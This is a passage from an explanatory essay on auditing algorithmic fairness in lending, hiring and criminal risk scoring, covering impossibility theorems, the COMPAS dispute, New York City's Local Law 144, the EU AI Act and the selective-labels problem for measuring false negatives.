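Applicants with the same risk fare equally well, and the true positive rates differ by 33 percentage points only because a larger share of group B's applicants are of the riskier kind.

Economists call this problem infra-marginality. The marginal applicant is the one at the threshold, and a lender that discriminates against a group demands a higher chance of repayment from that group's marginal applicant. The TPR averages over everyone who would repay, including people far from the threshold, so it varies with the mix of applicants even if the lender's standard does not. This can happen even when base rates are equal, as in Fan and colleagues' Gaussian example, where accepting everyone more likely than not to repay gives group b a much higher FNR because the lender has poorer information about that group.

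Equalising the TPRs in the table is expensive. The lender could raise B's rate to A's by accepting 439 of B's riskier applicants, losing an average of $1,000 on each, or $439,000 in total. Or it could lower A's rate to B's by rejecting 303 applicants who each have a 90% chance of repaying, forgoing $600 on each, or about $182,000 in total. A lender that only wants profit will therefore lower A's rate.

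Corbett-Davies and colleagues give an example from survey data on about 15,000 American adults. Diabetes is more common among Asian Americans (11%) than among white Americans (9%). If doctors screen everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, they test 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Among people without diabetes, the shares are 79% and 67%. To screen 75% of each group, doctors would have to use thresholds of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for white Americans. They would then miss some Asian Americans at relatively high risk and test some white Americans who have little to gain.

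The researchers also prove that this conflict is almost unavoidable. If risk is spread continuously within each group, the best policy gives the groups different selection rates and different FPRs for almost every set of risk distributions, meaning that a set drawn at random has zero probability of being an exception. Swapping the labels of the two classes turns an FPR into an FNR, so the theorem also covers equal opportunity, which requires equal TPRs. But it rules out only exact equality and does not show how large the gap will be. A lender with one threshold could still pass an audit that allows a gap of 5 percentage points if its groups were similar enough.

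### The impossibility results

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found an identity that links the error rates to precision, the share of accepted people who are positives. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The system accepts N · p · (1 − FNR) positives and N · (1 − p) · FPR negatives. By the definition of precision, it accepts (1 − precision) / precision negatives for every positive. Therefore

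(1 − p) · FPR = p · (1 − FNR) · (1 − precision) / precision,

and dividing by 1 − p gives the identity,

FPR = p / (1 − p) · (1 − precision) / precision · (1 − FNR).

The table works it through for two groups of 1,000 people, with a precision of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Positives | 500 | 300 |
| Positives accepted | 400 | 240 |
| Negatives accepted | 100 | 60 |
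| All negatives | 500 | 700 |
| FPR | 20% | 8.6% |

If base rates differ, a system that makes any false positives cannot have the same precision, FNR and FPR in both groups. Equalised odds requires equal FNRs and equal FPRs, so it rules out equal precision for such a system. The audit standard avoids this problem because it does not require equal FPRs. In the table, both groups have an FNR of 20% and the same precision.

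*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. Three conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly. The first is calibration within each group, which means that of the people in a group with a score of 70%, 70% are positives, and so on for every score. The second is that positives have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that negatives do too.

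A short calculation explains why. Let u be the average score of positives and v the average score of negatives, the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p · u + (1 − p) · v = p, which rearranges to v = p · (1 − u + v).

If this holds for two different values of p, 1 − u + v must be zero. Then v is zero and u is one, so every positive scores 100% and every negative scores 0%. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that relaxing the conditions slightly does not help much, because the base rates must then be nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect.

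The conflict disappears if only the positives' average scores have to match. With u at 80%, base rates of 50% and 30% give the negatives average scores of 20% and 8.6%, the same figures as in the table. So neither theorem rules out combining equal opportunity with calibrated scores, and neither settles whether a lender should use one threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel think the theorems mostly identify conflicts between criteria that were already flawed.

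*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) generalises the problem to any finite list of fairness criteria. It represents the difference between two groups' data as a vector, and each criterion measures that vector along one direction. If the groups differ but every criterion on the list is satisfied, the difference must lie in a direction that the list leaves out, so some other criterion is violated. This holds even when base rates are equal. A system can therefore meet both clauses of the audit standard and still violate another criterion. The theorem does not favour a single threshold either, because calibration also leaves differences undetected. It also counts any difference between the groups' data as possible unfairness, which Corbett-Davies and Goel would not accept.

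### The COMPAS dispute

Both impossibility results grew out of an argument about COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who reoffended within two years. It treated scores above 4 as high-risk. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to be labelled low-risk.

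ProPublica called these the false positive and false negative rates. If release is the favourable decision, its false positive rate is a false negative rate, so ProPublica's main complaint was that COMPAS violated equal opportunity.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the tool had equal precision, meaning that similar shares of the Black and white defendants it labelled high-risk went on to reoffend. Another group of critics, Flores and colleagues, found that the scores were calibrated by race. Chouldechova confirmed both findings on the records of 6,150 defendants. Precision was about equal at every cut-off from 4 upwards, but error rates differed at every cut-off, including the 7 that some critics preferred.

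Chouldechova's identity explains the pattern. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Even if precision and the false negative rate ProPublica measured had been equal across the two groups, the false positive rate it measured would have been 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The false negative rate was lower for Black defendants, which raises the ratio further.

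Both sides' figures were therefore correct. ProPublica measured the risk that someone who will not reoffend gets a high-risk label, which matters most to the defendant, while Northpointe measured how often a high-risk label proves correct, which matters to a judge who must act on it.

Corbett-Davies and Goel used the same records to work out what equal error rates would require. They estimated each defendant's risk of violent reoffending and supposed that a court detains anyone above 25%, which means detaining four people to prevent one violent crime. In the data, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. To detain the same share of harmless defendants in each group, the court would need thresholds of about 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The printed text reverses these two figures, but its argument requires the lower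 threshold for white defendants.) The court would then detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this could harm both groups, because most victims of violent crime know the offender and often belong to the same community.

A 2019 Idaho bill would have required equal error rates from tools that assess defendants before trial, but it did not pass.

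### When equal opportunity rules out useful accuracy

Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* that, on some data, no classifier that exactly satisfies equal opportunity makes fewer errors than accepting everybody or rejecting everybody. Their example, scaled here to 800 people, has four kinds of applicant.

| | Applicants | Chance of repaying | Would repay |
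|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, first kind | 300 | 45% | 135 |
| Group A, second kind | 100 | 75% | 75 |
| Group B, first kind | 200 | 75% | 150 |
| Group B, second kind | 200 | 80% | 160 |

Accepting everyone produces 280 errors, one for each defaulter. The most accurate rule rejects the 300 applicants with a 45% chance of repaying and makes 250 errors, but its TPR is 36% in group A and 100% in group B. To equalise the TPRs while still rejecting people in A, the lender must reject people in B who will probably repay. Lowering the TPR by one percentage point in both groups saves about 0.5 errors in A but adds about 2.1 in B, so accepting everyone produces the fewest errors if the TPRs must be equal. Allowing a 5-point gap between them reduces the errors only to about 278.

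The example depends on group B having no applicants below 50%. Pinzón and colleagues prove that if each group contains some people who are more likely than not to repay and some who are not, an equal-opportunity classifier can always do better than accepting or rejecting everyone. (If the two errors have different costs, the same argument works with the cost-based threshold instead of 50%.) Most large groups of applicants probably meet this condition, but the guaranteed improvement could be tiny. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2024), in *On the incompatibility of accuracy and equal opportunity*, went on to characterise when the two goals are compatible.

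### Separate thresholds and US law

Zeng and colleagues proved that the most accurate way to equalise TPRs is to set a separate threshold for each group. In the United States this is legally risky, because the lender has to take an applicant's race or sex into account in the decision, which lawyers call disparate treatment. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination on these and some other grounds in any aspect of a credit transaction, so a lender with a separate cut-off for each race or sex would be open to a direct challenge. Government bodies are also bound by the Equal Protection Clause of the Constitution, and in 2023 the Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions.

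Some designers therefore rule out separate thresholds from the start. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) describes a system with a single threshold for everyone, chosen by weighing missed high-risk cases, the number of interventions and disparities between groups.

The legal problem concerns one way of passing the audit, not the audit itself. A lender could also narrow its TPR gap by collecting better data or changing its model. An auditor who sorts past errors by group makes no decision about any applicant.

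The law also makes it hard to apply a single threshold as Corbett-Davies and colleagues intend, because the most accurate risk estimates may have to take group membership into account. Asian Americans are more likely to have diabetes than white Americans of the same age and weight for height. If a model leaves out race, a nominal threshold of 1.5% is in effect 1% for white patients and 3% for Asian patients. COMPAS leaves out sex, and about 55% of women with a score of 7 reoffend, compared with 65% of men. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a tool that scores men and women differently, on the ground that it was more accurate. But if a lender may not use race or sex in its model, and that information helps to predict repayment, its single threshold will hold the groups to different standards of risk.

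### What a single threshold can hide

Under a single threshold, people are disadvantaged when the lender knows too little about their group, as creditworthy applicants in group b are in the Gaussian example. Hardt and colleagues argue that equal opportunity shifts this burden to the decision-maker, which then has a reason to collect better data.

Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that worse data can also equalise error rates. They made the Broward County risk estimates for Black defendants less accurate by grouping low-risk and high-risk people together and giving them all the average. They measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, where 50% is no better than chance. Accuracy started at 76% for Black defendants and 75% for white defendants. The rates of wrongful detention became equal only when accuracy for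 Black defendants had fallen to 57%.

Whether this reply holds depends on which side of the threshold the average person falls. The average Black defendant had a 21% risk, below the 25% needed for detention, so blurring the scores led to more releases. For the lender with the 75% threshold, the average applicant in group B has a 66% chance of repaying. Without credit histories for B, the lender would score everyone in the group at 66% and reject them all, which would raise the group's FNR from 45.5% to 100%. Equal opportunity rewards better data on a disadvantaged group if its average member would be refused, but may reward worse data if that person would be accepted.

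The lender without histories for B would also pass the obvious checks for a single threshold. It applies a 75% threshold to everyone, and its scores are calibrated, because 66% of the people who score 66% would repay. Yet it turns away 400 applicants who each have a 90% chance of repaying. If it had their histories and chose to ignore them, this would be a form of redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that ignores such information and bases its scores on postcodes alone. They regard this as discrimination, and their remedy is to use all the relevant information.

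That remedy is hard to audit. Corbett-Davies and colleagues recommend a simple calibration test, which checks whether group membership still helps to predict the outcome once the risk score is known. The redlining bank would pass this test, and an auditor who has only scores, decisions and outcomes cannot tell what data the bank left out. Comparing TPRs would reveal a gap of 88 points between A and B. A difference in risk can also produce a gap, so this would not prove discrimination, but it would give the auditor a reason to ask what data the bank had. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) measures how far a classifier departs from a single threshold on true risk, and proves that more accurate classifiers depart less. Its method for training a classifier to keep this departure within a limit requires the true probabilities, which no lender knows.

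Risk estimates may also be wrong because the recorded outcomes are biased. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this bias perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning, but it distorts measured true positive rates as well as risk scores.

The critics of equal error rates do not insist on one threshold everywhere, either. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that when places are limited and people disagree about who should get them, as in college admissions, every efficient policy sets a threshold for each group, and these may differ. They also concede that a policy with a single parity requirement, such as equal FPRs, can sometimes be efficient, while equalised odds almost never is. Equal opportunity is also a single requirement. The critics object to letting a formula choose the thresholds. They would rather have policymakers weigh the consequences openly, and some of them have surveyed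 Americans about how to balance competing aims in programmes that allocate government benefits. An auditor could test a system against the survey answers only after someone had turned them into numbers.

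## The case for auditing selection rates, which need no outcome labels

A limit on false negatives, a limit on the TPR gap and a single risk threshold all depend on outcomes, which a lender never learns for the people it refuses (a problem known as selective labels). Selection rates require only each applicant's group and the decision. A lender or employer can have both on the day it decides, so an auditor does not have to wait years for loans to mature or for new employees to build a performance record.

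An auditor who compares selection rates also doesn't have to define merit. A lender can reduce "creditworthy" to missed payments, but an employer has no equivalent record of who is a good employee. Managers who write performance reviews may share the bias that the audit is meant to detect.

### The four-fifths rule

The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, generally treats a ratio below four fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of "adverse impact". This four-fifths rule comes from 1978 federal guidelines and is not the legal definition of discrimination. The EEOC describes it as "merely a rule of thumb", as quoted in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025).

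Suppose an employer's software advances 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants. The selection rates are 51.7% and 43.6%, so the impact ratio is 0.84 and the employer passes. The lender that accepted 76% of group A and 45% of group B has a ratio of 0.59 and fails.

A low ratio can also arise by chance. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, follow EEOC guidance in requiring a statistically significant difference as well. If s_a and s_b are the two selection rates, n_a and n_b the numbers of applicants, and s the selection rate of both groups together, they calculate

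z = (s_a − s_b) / √( s(1 − s)(1/n_a + 1/n_b) )

and require z to be at least 1.96. For the white and Black applicants above, z is 2.6. Chance is an unlikely explanation for that difference, but the employer still passes because the ratio is above 0.8. If the software also advanced 7 of 17 Native American women and 215 of 412 white men, the ratio between those groups would be 0.79 and z only 0.9. One more successful woman would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

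The rule is also lenient towards systems that accept most people. A lender that rejects 1% of group A and 19% of group B has an impact ratio of 0.82 and passes. An employer that selects 5% of one group and 3.9% of another has a ratio of 0.78, which is below the threshold, although the selection rates differ by only 1.1 percentage points.

### What New York City requires

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). The city enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The law covers software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates for a job or promotion, but only if the employer relies on the result alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within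 the past year.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations.

1. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor works out the selection rate of each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two.
2. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the "scoring rate" instead, which is the share of a category that scores above the median of all applicants.
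3. The auditor divides each rate by the highest one to get the impact ratio.
4. The auditor states how many people the calculations leave out because their sex or race is unknown. A category with less than 2% of the data may also be left out of the impact ratios.

Local Law 144 does not require false negative rates or any other figure that depends on whether the applicants could do the job.

The scoring rate is a weak measure when an employer interviews only the top few. Suppose two equally large groups have scores that follow bell curves centred on 50, with standard deviations of 5 and 10. Half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only people who score above 65, it interviews one in 15 members of the second group and one in 740 of the first.

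The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The city keeps no list of approved auditors. Employers must publish the audit date, the data source, the number of applicants in each category, the rates and the ratios. They must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

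The law sets no pass mark. The city's own sample audit of a tool that scores "culture fit" includes an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, and an employer with that result would only have to publish it. The department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no specific action after a bad result, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

### Few audits, and gaps in the published ones

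For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators searched for the documents that 391 employers should have published if the law applied to them. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They could not say that the other employers had broken the law, because an employer may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool has too little influence to count, or may have sent its notices by email. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is violating the law or exempt from it.

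Employers also have a reason not to publish. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help a plaintiff in a much larger discrimination case. This may explain why nearly all the ratios in these first reports were above 0.8.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits, published in 44 reports up to November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. A few low ratios are likely even if a tool treats everyone alike, because an audit can contain 23 ratios, many of them for small groups.

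Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the city does not allow auditors to infer it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a category has n known applicants, of whom m were selected, and x applicants are unclassified, the true selection rate could be anywhere between

m / (n + x) and (m + x) / (n + x).

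In the city's sample audit of a résumé screener, the software selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, and another 250 applicants were not classified by race. If all 250 were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 26.6%, if none of the 250 were selected, to 65.6%, if all were. Dividing by the white rate gives an impact ratio between 0.51 and 1.27. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios that could be checked might really be below 0.8. If the unclassified applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the classified ones, the figure would be 28%.

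Some audits contained little evidence about real applicants. The city allows "test data" when there are too few real records, and 16% of the reports used it. In one case, the auditor generated the scores with a random number function. Four companies using HireVue's tools seem to have published results from the same underlying analyses, so readers could not tell how much of the data came from each company.

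The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the responsible department. The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department saw no evidence of widespread violations and accepted 10 of 13 recommendations in full. It declined to look for violations beyond those in complaints. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits.)

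These failures have little to do with selection rates as a measure. An audit of false negative rates would have similar problems if employers decided for themselves whether the law applied, applicants withheld their race and nobody checked the reports.

### Passing overall and failing job by job

The city's rules have another weakness, this one in how auditors calculate the rates. An audit may combine data from several employers, even if they were hiring for different kinds of jobs. Bommasani and colleagues, mainly at Stanford University, studied what this pooling can hide.

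The data come from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database. The model then gave each applicant a score and recommended those above 0.5. The data cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

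Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio among these groups is 0.90, so the tool passes easily. The researchers then separately tested each position for which at least 30 applicants had stated their race. Because some of the many tests would find a difference by chance, they applied a statistical correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%.

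| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations at the most selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

(The summary in Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* describes the 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but they are shares of applications.)

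In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explains the pattern with a tool that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. Suppose 500 people from each of two groups apply for each kind of job.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 200 (40%) | 300 (60%) | 0.67 |
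| Finance jobs | 300 (60%) | 200 (40%) | 0.67 |
| All jobs | 500 (50%) | 500 (50%) | 1.00 |

Combining jobs can also create a disparity that no single job has. If one job accepts 80% of applicants from both groups and another accepts 20%, and most of group A apply for the first while most of group B apply for the second, B's overall selection rate will be much lower than A's. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend auditing each position separately. Error rates also need to be audited by position, since a tool could meet a false negative limit overall while rejecting most of the qualified applicants for one job.

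Group rates of any kind also don't show what happens to individuals. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, which is more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. The people who received no recommendation might therefore have succeeded elsewhere, but a person would need to apply to about 25 positions to be almost certain of one recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

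The study covers one vendor and a form of testing that many employers do not use. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, so the figures probably understate the problem. The researchers could show that the models recommended fewer Black applicants for certain jobs, but they could not calculate a false negative rate because they had no measure of which applicants would have done the job well.

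### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act instead places duties on the companies that develop and use AI systems, without prescribing a single statistic. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists hiring tools and credit scoring as high-risk uses. *Standardised bias?* explains that Article 10 requires developers to examine their training, validation and testing data for possible bias and to take steps to detect, prevent and mitigate it. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and developers must state the accuracy metrics and the levels achieved in the instructions for use.

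Neither article limits any error rate numerically or requires developers to report false negatives. A developer could choose overall accuracy as its metric and comply without revealing that most errors fall on qualified applicants. Davis and Schwemer find that the Act imposes no fairness requirement, because the final text omits a fairness principle that the European Parliament had proposed (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law*, 2026). They think any precise rules on fairness are likely to come from technical standards or from related duties such as non-discrimination.

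The relevant standard, prEN 18283 on managing bias in AI systems, was still in development in 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. Its scope, which the German standards body DIN published in *Artificial Intelligence*, covers concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, including bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". If the final standard keeps this approach, companies will have considerable freedom to decide which disparities count. The scope mentions no error rate or limit. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the standards bodies agreed in October 2025 to allow publication without a formal vote if the public consultation ends in approval, so the final text could follow quickly.

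The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The proposal was part of the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU has since adopted.

### The retreat from disparate impact in Washington

In US law, disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. Impact ratios are evidence of disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules.

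The EEOC has since begun to dismantle the tools for measuring it. *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied* (Morrissette, 2026) reports that the agency voted on 21 July 2026 to scrap the EEO-1 report, in which larger employers state the race and sex of their staff each year. Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports* explains that the vote was to publish a proposal, not to end the reports immediately. New York City's audit rules take their racial and sex categories from the same report, so the city might have to write its own definitions if the report is scrapped. The EEOC also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These appear to be the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

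However, Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, so an agency cannot repeal it, and individuals can still sue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a Black job seeker says that companies using Workday's screening software turned him down for more than 100 positions because of his race, age and disability. According to Dunham, the judge has ruled that federal discrimination law can treat Workday as an employer because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do themselves.

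Some states have their own testing rules, such as a 2021 Colorado law that requires insurers to test whether their algorithms and outside consumer data lead to unfair discrimination. A 2023 draft of the detailed rules for life insurers would have required them to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses and compare approval rates, which are selection rates rather than error rates. Insurers would have had to investigate further if a statistically significant difference reached 5 percentage points.

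### Equal rates for unequal treatment

The main objection to all these rules, which Hardt and colleagues raise against demographic parity, is that selection rates can be equal even when choices are careful in one group and careless in the other. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply for a job and 300 in each group are qualified. The employer assesses group A carefully and picks from group B at random.

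| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, selected | 270 | 90 |
| Unqualified, selected | 30 | 210 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 30% |
| TPR | 90% | 30% |

The impact ratio is 1, but a qualified member of B is seven times as likely to be rejected as a qualified member of A.

The rule can also flag a system that treats qualified people equally. When the lender equalised its TPRs at 90%, its selection rates were 76% and 60%, a ratio of 0.79. A lender that predicted repayment perfectly would have a ratio of 0.63. It could raise the ratio to 0.8 by rejecting 175 creditworthy applicants from group A, which would create a TPR gap of 22 points.

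A selection rate mixes both kinds of decision. With a base rate of p,

selection rate = p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR.

An auditor who knows a group's selection rate and base rate, but not the individual outcomes, can only narrow its TPR to a range. The original lender accepts 76% of group A, where 80% would repay, so A's TPR could be anywhere from 70% to 95%. It accepts 45% of group B, where half would repay, so B's could be anywhere from 0% to 90%. The auditor cannot tell from these figures which group's creditworthy applicants fare worse.

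Defenders of selection rates can reply that a crude test is better than a precise one that no auditor can run. The Stanford study supports them, because it found adverse impact in data that could not be used to calculate a false negative rate. US employment law also allows for merit at a later stage. A low impact ratio can be enough to start an investigation, and the employer can then defend its method by showing that it is related to the job. Only employers with low ratios have to produce that evidence, so this is much cheaper than collecting outcomes for everyone.

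This two-stage approach deals well with false alarms. The lender that predicts perfectly would fail the first test, but it could show that its decisions match who repays. The approach does not help the qualified applicants in group B whom the careless employer rejects, because an impact ratio of 1 gives no one a reason to investigate.

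## Whether an auditor can observe false negatives

By comparing true positive rates, an auditor could detect an employer who chooses carefully from group A and at random from group B, but only if the auditor knew which rejected applicants were qualified. Employers rarely learn this. Similarly, a lender's records don't show which rejected applicants would have repaid, and those are the applicants an auditor would need to count to calculate the false negative rate.

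Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants and accepts 600, of whom 540 repay. If r of the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid, then

FNR = r / (540 + r).

Since r could be any number from 0 to 400, the FNR could be anything from 0 to 42.6%. The lender meets a 15% limit only if at most 95 of the 400 would have repaid, and an auditor cannot determine this from more data on accepted applicants. If the applicants come from two groups of 500 with identical records, the TPR gap between the groups could also be anything from 0 to 42.6 percentage points.

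*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) credits Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and others with formalising this selective labels problem in 2017. The problem also affects policing. In an example from *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019), officers learn whether someone is carrying contraband only if they search that person.

An auditor can easily overlook this problem because it is still possible to calculate an FNR. An auditor who looks only at accepted applicants will find an FNR of zero for the system that accepted them. Testing a new model on the same people gives a higher figure but still leaves out everyone the old system rejected. The Taiwanese data that Fan and colleagues used cover only existing cardholders. In those data, the ordinary random forest's FNR of 5.8% comes to about 1,355 of the 23,364 clients who did not default. If the card issuer had already turned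 away another 10,000 creditworthy applicants, the FNR of the whole process would be 34%, but an auditor could not tell this from the data. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that the accuracy figures companies produce to comply with the EU's AI Act could be wrong for the same reason.

### Accepting some applicants at random

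The most reliable remedy is to accept a random sample of the people the system rejects. Suppose the lender gives loans to 40 of the 400, chosen at random, and 20 repay. This suggests that about 200 of the 400 would have repaid, so the estimated FNR is 200 / 740, or 27%. With only 40 loans, the true share of repayers among the rejected could plausibly be from 35% to 65%, which puts the FNR between roughly 20% and 33%. That whole range is above 15%, so the sample is enough to show that the lender breaks a 15% limit.

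The method assumes that the lottery is random and that the winners borrow on the usual terms. If loan officers could veto some of the winners, the remaining winners would probably repay more often than the other rejected applicants would have.

The main drawback is the cost to the lender, which is $40,000 for the 40 loans at the earlier figures of $1,000 gained on each repaid loan and $3,000 lost on each default. A sample of this size also gives only an imprecise estimate of the gap between groups. If the lender had drawn 20 people from each of two equal groups and half of each sample had repaid, the estimated gap would be zero, but the true gap could be as large as 12 points.

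A lender can learn more about false negatives from the same number of loans by choosing more people from just below the threshold, where false negatives are probably most common, and correcting for this in the calculation. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) uses a similar approach to check AI systems that label records such as job postings. The method sorts the records by score, checks a first batch of flagged and unflagged ones, and uses the results to choose which records to check next. In one test, a first batch of 400 records contained only four missed cases, and the method gave no verdict.

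Cases with unknown outcomes can also help. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) simulates audits that estimate a TPR gap from 1,000 cases with known outcomes and 20,000 without. This method suits an auditor who can choose at random which outcomes to look up. A lender knows outcomes only for the applicants it accepted, who are not a random sample however many there are.

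### Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release far more defendants than others. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), Lakkaraju and others (2017) used these differences to compare algorithms with judges, through a method called contraction. This method starts with the defendants a lenient judge released, since their outcomes are on record. The algorithm removes those it rates riskiest until as few remain as a stricter judge released, and the researchers compare how many in each group reoffended. They found that algorithms could do better than some judges.

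Contraction measures failures among released defendants, which are false positives if release is the favourable decision. The same differences in leniency can narrow the range for false negatives. Suppose a lender randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to each of two loan officers.

| | Strict officer | Lenient officer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 600 | 900 |
| Accepted and repaid | 540 | 690 |
| Rejected | 400 | 100 |

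The lenient officer had between 690 and 790 creditworthy applicants, depending on how many of the 100 rejected applicants would have repaid. Because the assignment was random, the strict officer had about the same number. The strict officer therefore rejected between 150 and 250 creditworthy applicants, a false negative rate between 21.7% and 31.6%. An auditor could also run a program on the lenient officer's files, where only 100 outcomes are missing.

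Comparing a lenient loan officer with a stricter one requires assigning applicants to them at random, and the officers must not affect repayment except through their approval decisions. If the lenient officer also offers smaller loans, more borrowers may repay because the loans are easier to afford. A greater problem is that once a program replaces both officers, every applicant faces the same threshold, so there are no differences in leniency to compare. The lender could restore some variation by giving a random share of applicants a lower threshold, but that is another form of random acceptance.

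### Relying on assumptions about the rejected

Without a lottery or a lenient officer, an auditor has to assume something about the people the lender rejected. A common assumption is that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that accepted and rejected applicants with identical files are equally likely to repay. If officers accept half of the applicants with short credit records and 80% of those accepted repay, the auditor concludes that 80% of the rejected half would have repaid too. Liu and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the missing outcomes do not prevent an exact comparison of algorithms, provided that every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance.

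Both conditions often fail. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that judges probably rely on information that is not in the file. If loan officers do the same and judge well, the applicants they reject are worse risks than the ones they accept with the same file, and the auditor will overestimate the FNR. A program that uses only the file avoids this problem but fails the second condition, because it rejects everyone below its threshold and so leaves no accepted applicants with similar scores.

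An auditor can also train a model to predict the missing outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses how errors in these predictions distort the measured disparity. Suppose half of the rejected applicants in each of the two groups of 500 would have repaid, but the model predicts 60% for group A and 40% for group B. The auditor would then calculate FNRs of 31% and 23%, a gap of 8 percentage points, even though the true FNRs are equal.

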